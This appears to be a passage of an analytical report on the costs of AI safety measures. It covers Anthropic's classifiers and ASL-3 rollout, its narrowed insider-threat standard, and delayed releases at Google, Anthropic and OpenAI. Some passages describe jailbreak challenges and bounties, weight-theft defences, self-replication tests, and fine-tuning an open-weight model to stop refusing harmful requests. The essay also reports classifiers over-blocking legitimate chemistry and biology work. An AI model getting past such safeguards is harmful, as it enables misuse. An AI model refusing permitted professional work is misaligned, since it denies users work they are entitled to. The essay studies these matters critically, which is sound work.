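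If a developer can't get more chips, classifier overhead reduces the traffic it can serve. With the 2025 system's overhead of 23.7 per cent, the same chips can serve only about 81 per cent as much traffic, so the developer would have to turn away almost a fifth of its business. With its successor's overhead of 1 per cent, the developer would lose only about 1 per cent. A budget holder would therefore have had good reason to refuse the 2025 system, but much less reason to refuse its successor.

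Neither paper includes the cost of the researchers' time. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If each had worked on it for a full year at a cost of $1 million, surely an overestimate, the imaginary developer would recover the $29 million through lower bills in less than two months. So once a company has committed to using classifiers, it can profit from paying its safety researchers to make the classifiers cheaper.

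### Customers the classifiers block by mistake

The papers also leave out the revenue a developer loses when it blocks legitimate users. Averages over all traffic hide this loss because the mistakes fall mostly on a few professions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of ordinary users' chemistry queries, about nine times the increase for traffic as a whole. They also wrongly blocked 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems. A chemist who asked twenty such questions a day would lose about five answers, and her employer might then move its whole contract elsewhere, including programming work that the classifiers had not affected.

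Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. A developer that saves money on computing can therefore spend some of it on a larger classifier to reduce the mistakes that affect chemists, or keep the savings.

This problem became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it thought could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic accepted a worse product for biologists so that it could start selling to everybody else, rather than delay general release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

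Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, publicly called them "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. By August, these changes had cut the number of biology queries going to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. If nearly all of them went there at launch, about one in seven still did. These included work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, offers vetted scientists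 an access programme for a version with looser biology safeguards, but only the first participants had joined by then.

Customers also pay for some requests that are blocked by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has answered. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If the customer has automatic switching turned on, the weaker model's answer is charged separately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out whether the original model or the weaker one had completed a task.

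Anthropic hasn't published how much business it lost to wrong blocks, but the loss could easily exceed the computing cost. If the imaginary developer earns $100 million a year from life-science customers and wrong blocks drive away a fifth of that business, it would lose $20 million a year in revenue, twice what it pays to run the 2026 classifiers.

### The price at adoption and the price later

When Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its published estimate of the overhead was still 23.7 per cent. The true figure for a model as expensive as Opus 4 was probably lower, but the 1 per cent figure from 2026 understates what the company agreed to. If the hypothetical developer had adopted the older system in May 2025 and replaced it in January 2026, it would have paid about $158 million over those eight months and $10 million a year after that.

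The executives may well have expected the burden to shrink. If so, they were agreeing to a large but temporary burden, and a fair estimate of the concession lies somewhere between the two figures. They had some reason for optimism because, before anyone had to decide on deployment, their researchers had already turned a prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic into a system that refused very little.

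This is Karnofsky's strategy of making safeguards less burdensome, which lets safety researchers use engineering to get safeguards adopted when argument might fail. The 2025 project also had support from the top, since Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, helped choose its direction. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the burden of safeguards but very little about whether staff had to persuade a reluctant company.

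Better engineering can't keep classifiers' overhead and refusal rates low for good, because each more capable model may need a broader classifier. Five months before Fable 5 launched, researchers reported an overhead of about 1 per cent and a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, but Anthropic still had to give up nearly all of the model's biology work at launch.

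## Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic first put its classifiers on a publicly available model on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The classifiers were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that encode it. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's earlier models had run under lighter safeguards, ASL-2, which relied mainly on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on keeping out opportunistic thieves.

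Anthropic documented this decision much more fully than OpenAI documented GPT-2's release. It published its policy, a report on the activation, and a redacted version of an internal report on the safeguards. But all three are the company's own accounts, and they don't name anyone who argued for or against the decision.

### The policy in May 2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when Opus 4 came out had four capability thresholds.

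| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had yet to specify |
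| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard and a written case that it has contained the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard |

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. To judge whether a model has crossed it, Anthropic assumes that attackers have funding and up to a year, then compares what they could do with the model to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023.

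The policy required Anthropic to test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one it had tested, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic then had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't do so for a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

Staff wrote up the evidence, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The officer is an employee whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and any internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They didn't need either body's consent to release a model. Other employees could comment on the evidence and report breaches anonymously,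 but had no veto.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the two could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending some questions to a weaker model. Without such measures, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also have to pause training any equally capable model until it met the security standard.

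### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

Anthropic started work on these safeguards long before any model required them. In October 2024, it published its plans for ASL-3 and said its teams were already building the deployment safeguards. The plans included classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, vetting for trusted users, and two-person approval for access to model weights.

Early in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concluded that it was far enough below CBRN-3 to stay under ASL-2, though the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing the model to give its next frontier model the stronger protections, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to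 need practice with them.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had improved only modestly and was not near the threshold.

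Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 was less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, so its policy required it to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold. By then it could apply ASL-3, find equally good temporary measures, change the policy, or hold the model back. It had more freedom earlier, after 3.7 Sonnet, when it chose to prepare the protections for a model that might not need them. An advocate inside the company would have had the most room to change the outcome then.

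The order of events also affects how much of a sacrifice the safeguards should count as. An executive who thought the policy was fixed might have funded the early work for commercial reasons alone, because without it Opus 4 could have come out late, or with most of its biology capabilities blocked, as Fable 5 did thirteen months later. An executive who thought the policy could be relaxed would have compared ASL-3 with releasing Opus 4 under the old protections, which made every part of ASL-3 an extra burden.

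### Safeguards against misuse

The deployment standard covers all four kinds of weapon, but at launch the classifiers blocked only material related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it was considering whether to extend them to the other three. The classifiers were also smaller than the ones outsiders had attacked in earlier tests, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that they might therefore be easier to bypass.

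Part of the evidence that the safeguards would resist jailbreaks came from a public challenge on an earlier system. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 test prompts. The classifiers it was about to release blocked 99.7 per cent of them.

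Anthropic backed the classifiers up in several ways:

- **Offline monitoring.** Larger classifiers read conversations after they have happened. They can't stop an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the faster classifiers missed.
- **A bounty.** Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. If a skilled attacker needs 50 hours to find one, the top award works out at $520 an hour.
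- **Outside intelligence.** Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
- **Rapid retraining.** When somebody reported a jailbreak, Anthropic could have a language model write many variations on it and train the classifiers on those. In one test this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. On a set of difficult biology questions, however, it raised the share of false alarms from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

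Organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block could apply for an exemption. Anthropic manually checked that each applicant was genuine, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules. It then lifted specific blocks and kept monitoring the account.

Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as significantly obstructing the most likely routes to harm, and expected a good universal jailbreak to still be publicly available on perhaps 10–20% of days, or fewer. It rejected stricter interpretations partly because they could involve "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Cost therefore helped determine what counted as compliance, which is roughly what someone pessimistic about insiders' influence would predict.

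Another objection is that the classifiers addressed only one class of harm and did nothing about others, such as fraud or cyberattacks. This is a fair criticism of ASL-3 as a safety measure, but it matters less for the strong claim, which is about cost. The narrowness does affect cost indirectly, because a filter that covers only biological weapons annoys far fewer customers than a general one.

### Security for the weights

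Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. Employees' computers would run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code needed extra review. Anyone who wanted access to model weights had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person.

The unusual control was a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because a large model's weights are an enormous file. If they came to one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, and somebody would probably notice in that time. Anthropic hasn't published its real figures, and it called its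 first version of these limits preliminary. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief already inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out undetected.

### What ASL-3 cost

Anthropic published very little about the price of any of this.

| Safeguard | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | "Moderate" extra computing | The overhead on Opus 4 and the share of requests blocked by mistake |
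| Offline monitoring | Nothing on cost | Computing and staff |
| Bounty | The range of awards | The total paid |
| Exemptions | That staff vet applicants by hand | Staff time, and customers who gave up or went elsewhere |
| Security | The share of employees in security, and a remark about engineering speed | Spending, and delays to researchers |

The classifiers were probably the most expensive item. Even a third of the 23.7 per cent overhead from the January 2025 experiments would add substantially to the cost of running a flagship product. The bounty was cheap by comparison, since a hundred maximum awards would total $2.6 million.

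Security staff cost more than that, but it's hard to tell how many Anthropic hired because of ASL-3. The security standard called for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, or $26 million a year if each cost $500,000. However, in May 2024 Anthropic had reported that around 8 per cent of its staff did security-adjacent work. The definitions may differ, and the company was growing, so it may well have hired more security staff. But the requirement doesn't seem to have forced it to devote a larger share of its workforce to security.

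Researchers probably lost some time too. Anthropic said that its changes to code review hadn't significantly slowed engineering, partly because it used Claude to help with routine reviews. It didn't say the same about two-person approval or the limits on outgoing data. If 200 employees each asked for access to weights twice a week, and each request took 15 minutes of somebody's time, the company would lose 100 hours a week, the equivalent of two to three full-time jobs. Waiting for approval could waste more time than handling the request, for instance if an experiment sat idle overnight.

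Anthropic reported no delay to Opus 4. This probably saved it a lot of money, since delaying a flagship model by a month could easily cost more in lost sales than everything else on the list combined.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Those costs could still have been material, because a company can consider a large cost reasonable. But the wording suggests that none of Anthropic's leaders saw ASL-3 as a great sacrifice in retrospect.

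### What Anthropic gained from ASL-3

The security controls protect Anthropic as well as the public. The model weights are among the company's most valuable property, and a competitor who stole them would get for free a model that Anthropic had spent heavily to train. Business customers also want evidence that a supplier is secure. Anthropic would therefore presumably have bought much of this security anyway, and some of it may have had no net cost.

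The biology classifiers are more likely to have been a real concession, because few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, and some would pay extra for one without that restriction.

Sceptics can reply that Anthropic sells itself on safety, so even the classifiers work as advertising. This objection has some merit, as it did with GPT-2. Journalist Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) cites an interview in which Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that somebody might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. That got attention, but it is an odd thing to tell customers on a product's launch day, and it invites regulatory scrutiny.

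The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break its classifiers. A company that wanted only the reputation could have announced ASL-3 with much weaker classifiers, since hardly anyone outside the company could have told the difference. But a company known for safety loses more than its rivals do if it's caught breaking its own policy, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to do the work properly. Nobody has estimated how much money that reason was worth, so whether the classifiers cost Anthropic more than they benefited it commercially is a matter of judgement. They probably did in 2025, when they used the most computing power.

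### The narrowed security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed which thieves its security standard had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

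Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people gain access to a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they don't add much to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the main worry is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

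The timing suggests another explanation, that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard and lowered it in order to launch. Anthropic's stated reasons also have gaps. It didn't say how many employees fell into the excluded group. If most of its researchers did, the change also weakened protection against outsiders, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. And someone who stole the weights for commercial reasons might let them spread to people with worse intentions.

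None of this proves that Anthropic broke its policy, since it may have met the old standard with temporary measures too burdensome to keep up. Defending against a company's own researchers is probably the most disruptive kind of security. It can mean having a second person inspect every command that touches the weights, or cutting research systems off from the internet. Anthropic didn't cite the burden as a reason for the change. Still, it adopted more than 100 controls that its engineers could tolerate and dropped a requirement that might have slowed them badly, which is some evidence for the pessimistic view.

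The change came up again that November in Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the security standard still covered corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its commitments.

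Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He and Karnofsky also said that the May revision had put this kind of attack out of scope, because they read "insiders" as including people at a cloud provider who have access to the machines. Habryka thought this went well beyond the word's normal meaning. He had assumed that the excluded group was 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that the new reading raised it to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but he said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

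Habryka didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and he put the chance of any of the three companies attempting such a theft within a year at about 6 per cent. His complaint was about what the company had promised. If Karnofsky's reading is right, Anthropic kept its promise but had promised much less than many readers thought.

Lovely's complaint concerns an older promise, made in 2023, that Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of ASL-4. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic hadn't hidden the change, since the policy's changelog records that it dropped the commitment in March 2025, saying it added unnecessary complexity. Lovely's broader point still holds, because Anthropic judges its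 own compliance and outsiders can penalise it only by damaging its reputation.

### Whether a policy stores up advocacy

Nobody who built these safeguards has published an account of an argument over whether to adopt them. The closest thing is Anthropic's recollection, in February 2026, that it had hoped the policy would work as an "internal forcing function", making safeguards a condition of launching models so that a large and growing organisation would take them seriously. It believes this worked, and gives the classifiers as an example. Anthropic has an interest in calling its policy a success, but the explanation is also a little unflattering, because it implies that even a company founded by people worried about AI would have made slower progress without the policy.

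A policy like this can help safety staff even if the people who argued for it in 2023 have left, because it changes who has to win the argument. Executives who want to skip the classifiers have to propose an amendment, get the board to approve it, and publish the change before it takes effect. Employees can also read summaries of the evidence and compare the company's actions with its promises. If there were no policy, a safety researcher who wanted better classifiers would have to persuade executives while a finished model waited for release and competitors shipped theirs.

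Anthropic could also weaken the policy's commitments. The policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic didn't use this clause for Opus 4. But the May amendment, which edited a footnote about insiders, showed that it could change a requirement just before a launch and face only some criticism online. Deleting the classifier requirement that week would have been much more embarrassing, so the policy probably protected Anthropic's most visible promises best.

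Anthropic's founders ran the company when it adopted the policy, so the policy may mostly reflect their own views rather than their employees'. Some of the credit also belongs outside the company. Anthropic says it designed the policy in the spirit of a framework from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and with which Karnofsky had developed the idea. Safety staff did contribute afterward by building the classifiers and writing the reports that the two decision-makers relied on. It is unknown whether Anthropic's leaders would have accepted a weaker version if these employees had wanted one. ASL-3 passes the test of adoption and probably the test of gross cost, but it is weak evidence that staff made a reluctant company do something.

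### The protections after 2025

Anthropic never resolved the doubt that had led it to activate ASL-3. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial to see how much the models helped people in practice, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before the trial ended. Anthropic said it had kept working to improve the safeguards since May 2025.

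When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it loosened many of its other commitments but kept this one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, access controls and security controls. Fable 5's biology classifier was far broader than Opus 4's, and the later access programme for vetted scientists continued the exemptions Anthropic had offered from the beginning.

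Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered ASL-3. In October 2024, the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that the level of ability it had first set required ASL-3. In May 2026, a month before Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That threshold is closer to the old CBRN-4 threshold than to the one that led to ASL-3 for Opus 4.

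## Releases held back between 2021 and 2025, as later accounts describe them

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a policy and a report that outsiders could check its decision against. For several releases that developers held back, most of the evidence comes from later accounts by executives, former employees and reporters. Some of these delays may have cost far more than a set of classifiers. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

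### Google's chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who built it in the 20% of his time that Google let staff spend on their own ideas. According to Business Insider (2023), his colleague Noam Shazeer recalled that De Freitas got few staff of his own and recruited helpers who neglected their day jobs.

Google described a chatbot then called Meena in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the executives decided it didn't meet Google's principles on safety and fairness.

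Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA and trained with more data and computing power. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives still wouldn't let the public try LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two men to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a chatbot company.

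Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He said the company dropped the idea after his conclusions caused controversy inside Google, which later fired him and said his concerns had no merit. If Lemoine is right, he did delay the release, but only because the controversy made it more embarrassing for Google.

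It is hard to say who else inside Google deserves credit. A spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and Google had barred wider releases for various reasons, but he named no reviewers. Pichai had announced the principles in 2018, around the time Google dropped a contract to help the US military identify drone targets. Many employees had opposed the contract, and their protest, though about weapons rather than chatbots, may have helped produce the rules that later kept Meena private.

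Google's treatment of its best-known internal critic, Timnit Gebru, suggests that executives were not simply deferring to their ethics staff. Gebru, who studied AI ethics at the company, left in late 2020, while Google was withholding programs like LaMDA. She said Google fired her because she refused to retract a paper on the risks of such programs and then complained about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous.

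The best rival explanation is that Google expected to gain commercially from the delay. Current and former employees told reporters that years of controversy had made executives afraid that a public demonstration might damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. If they thought a bad launch had a one-in-ten chance of costing Alphabet 1 per cent of that revenue, the expected loss would be about $280 million, probably more than anyone expected to earn from an experimental chatbot.

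Google said LaMDA wasn't ready for release. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Tools built on LaMDA did sometimes invent restaurants.

Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that unreadiness doesn't fully explain why it hadn't released a chatbot earlier. By the start of February 2023, Fortune (2023) was citing an internal memo in which Google told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on. Google later said it had wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect.

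The company also considered relaxing its standards. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the staff responsible for upholding the principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a score of 100 per cent on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness. Executives had turned down Meena partly on fairness grounds. The reviews probably did hold products back, since Google would have had little reason to lower the bar if they had been a formality. But Google was willing to lower it as soon as waiting seemed likely to hurt the company, which is what the pessimistic view predicts.

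In hindsight, the delay hurt Google badly. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days, and in August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas through a licensing deal with Character that *The Wall Street Journal* put at $2.7 billion. Executives in 2021 can't have expected either. An earlier launch might not have secured the lead anyway, since a version of LaMDA that satisfied Google's reviewers could have been as dull as Meta's BlenderBot. Meta released that chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and it drew little interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

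### The first Claude, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic's case differs from Google's because its chief executive himself says he held the model back for safety. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published six days before releasing Claude, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It added that it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

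Billy Perrigo gives a slightly later date in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME*. He writes that Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, and that Dario Amodei decided to continue internal safety testing to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him, "but it's not totally clear-cut." NDTV reported that Amodei gave much the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, saying an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks.

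Accounts differ on when Claude was released. Most say March 2023, but Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, from July 2023, says Claude became public in 2022, with access limited to users Anthropic approved. If the model was ready at the end of August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023, the delay was about six and a half months. It was longer if the spring 2022 version was good enough to release, and shorter if giving the first approved users access counts as a release.

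Perrigo estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure. It depends on whether Claude would have had something like ChatGPT's success, which surprised even OpenAI. Amodei must have expected to give up something, since a startup with the best chatbot in the world could hope for customers and investors, but he had much less reason to expect a loss of billions.

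Anthropic also gained from the decision. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, so that those companies will copy the practice.

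Anthropic could probably have released something like ChatGPT in 2022 if it had wanted to, despite its small size. It had just raised $580 million, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview with plenty of rough edges. Still, Anthropic may have been unable to launch a product that year. It had about 40 employees in April, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and about 50 by the summer. It had never sold anything, whereas OpenAI had been selling access to its models for two years. To serve the public, Anthropic would have needed servers, billing, customer support and people to deal with abuse.

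The March 2023 release date fits all three explanations for the delay. If Amodei was worried about a race, he had less reason to wait once ChatGPT had started one. If Anthropic wasn't ready, it had the winter to catch up. If executives had doubted that people wanted a chatbot, those doubts were gone by then.

Withholding Claude may not have prevented the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (*The Atlantic*, 2023) that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread within OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT. If those rumours led OpenAI to launch sooner, Anthropic gave up its lead and still set off the competition, which would make its sacrifice less useful but just as large.

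Amodei made the decision to delay, and Perrigo, who interviewed him and nine senior employees, doesn't describe anyone persuading him. So the delay, whatever it cost, isn't evidence of insiders' influence.

Amodei has since claimed more broadly, in his November 2026 essay, that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A month earlier he had defended the company against a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of costly choices. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the list, which includes the biology filters, a delay to a later model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, but not the 2022 Claude.

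Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Amodei had conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz added that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a short-term cost.

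### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI described its work in the intervening months in the model's system card, a report on its risks and safeguards. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, to look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found that they couldn't do so effectively. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, and reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content.

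OpenAI also gave a reason that resembles Amodei's. It wrote that it had taken so long to release the model partly because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would make other developers hurry and lower their safety standards. Expert forecasters it consulted about different launch plans predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI considered the six-month delay but decided against it.

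OpenAI has given inconsistent figures for how long the safety work took. The system card lists eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration, while the launch announcement mentions six months spent making the model safer. Going by the calendar, a little over seven months were available.

The public could also use a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's official release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI presented its safety work as complete. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Some users got inaccurate or unhinged answers, and Fox Business reported that Microsoft had to limit the length of chats. This early access makes it harder to believe that safety alone determined OpenAI's release date.

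Ordinary product development is the most plausible rival explanation. A pretrained model continues text but follows instructions poorly, so OpenAI had to train it further on human feedback regardless of any safety concerns. The same kind of training teaches a model to be useful and to refuse requests. OpenAI was also building ChatGPT during these months, and then trying to keep it running.

Holding back GPT-4 had a moderate cost relative to what executives expected to earn. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI was forecasting $200 million of revenue for 2023. Even if all of that were to come from GPT-4, seven months would have been worth about $117 million, and OpenAI would have needed most of those months anyway. No competitor was selling a comparable model, so waiting put little of OpenAI's lead at risk. Its safety staff clearly did a lot of the work, but the system card doesn't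 mention anyone asking for a later release date.

### OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025

The delay with the clearest dates was much shorter. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, for the first time since GPT-2. He postponed it twice. On 10 June he said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time, a reason unrelated to safety. On 11 July he said OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released two models, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August.

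The safety delay therefore lasted between 18 and 22 days, depending on which day of the following week OpenAI had planned to launch. For the other delays described here, the developers did not announce a planned launch date beforehand.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In OpenAI's main safety study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the steps a skilled attacker might take. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

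The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on biology, but not by enough to substantially increase what an attacker could already do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached the High level. The researchers wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

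This was a serious test because it measured the model after an attack on its safeguards. But people will keep fine-tuning the weights for years with better methods and data, and a 2025 study can only estimate how far they will get. Each stronger public model also raises the baseline for comparison, as happened with GPT-2.

A rival release may also explain the delay. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model, on 11 July, the same day that Altman announced the second postponement. An OpenAI executive might well have wanted to avoid publishing a model that looked weak beside it. But the dates also support OpenAI's explanation. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models, including Kimi K2, whose public weights they could hardly have tested before 11 July, so OpenAI must have done at least some of its safety testing during the delay.

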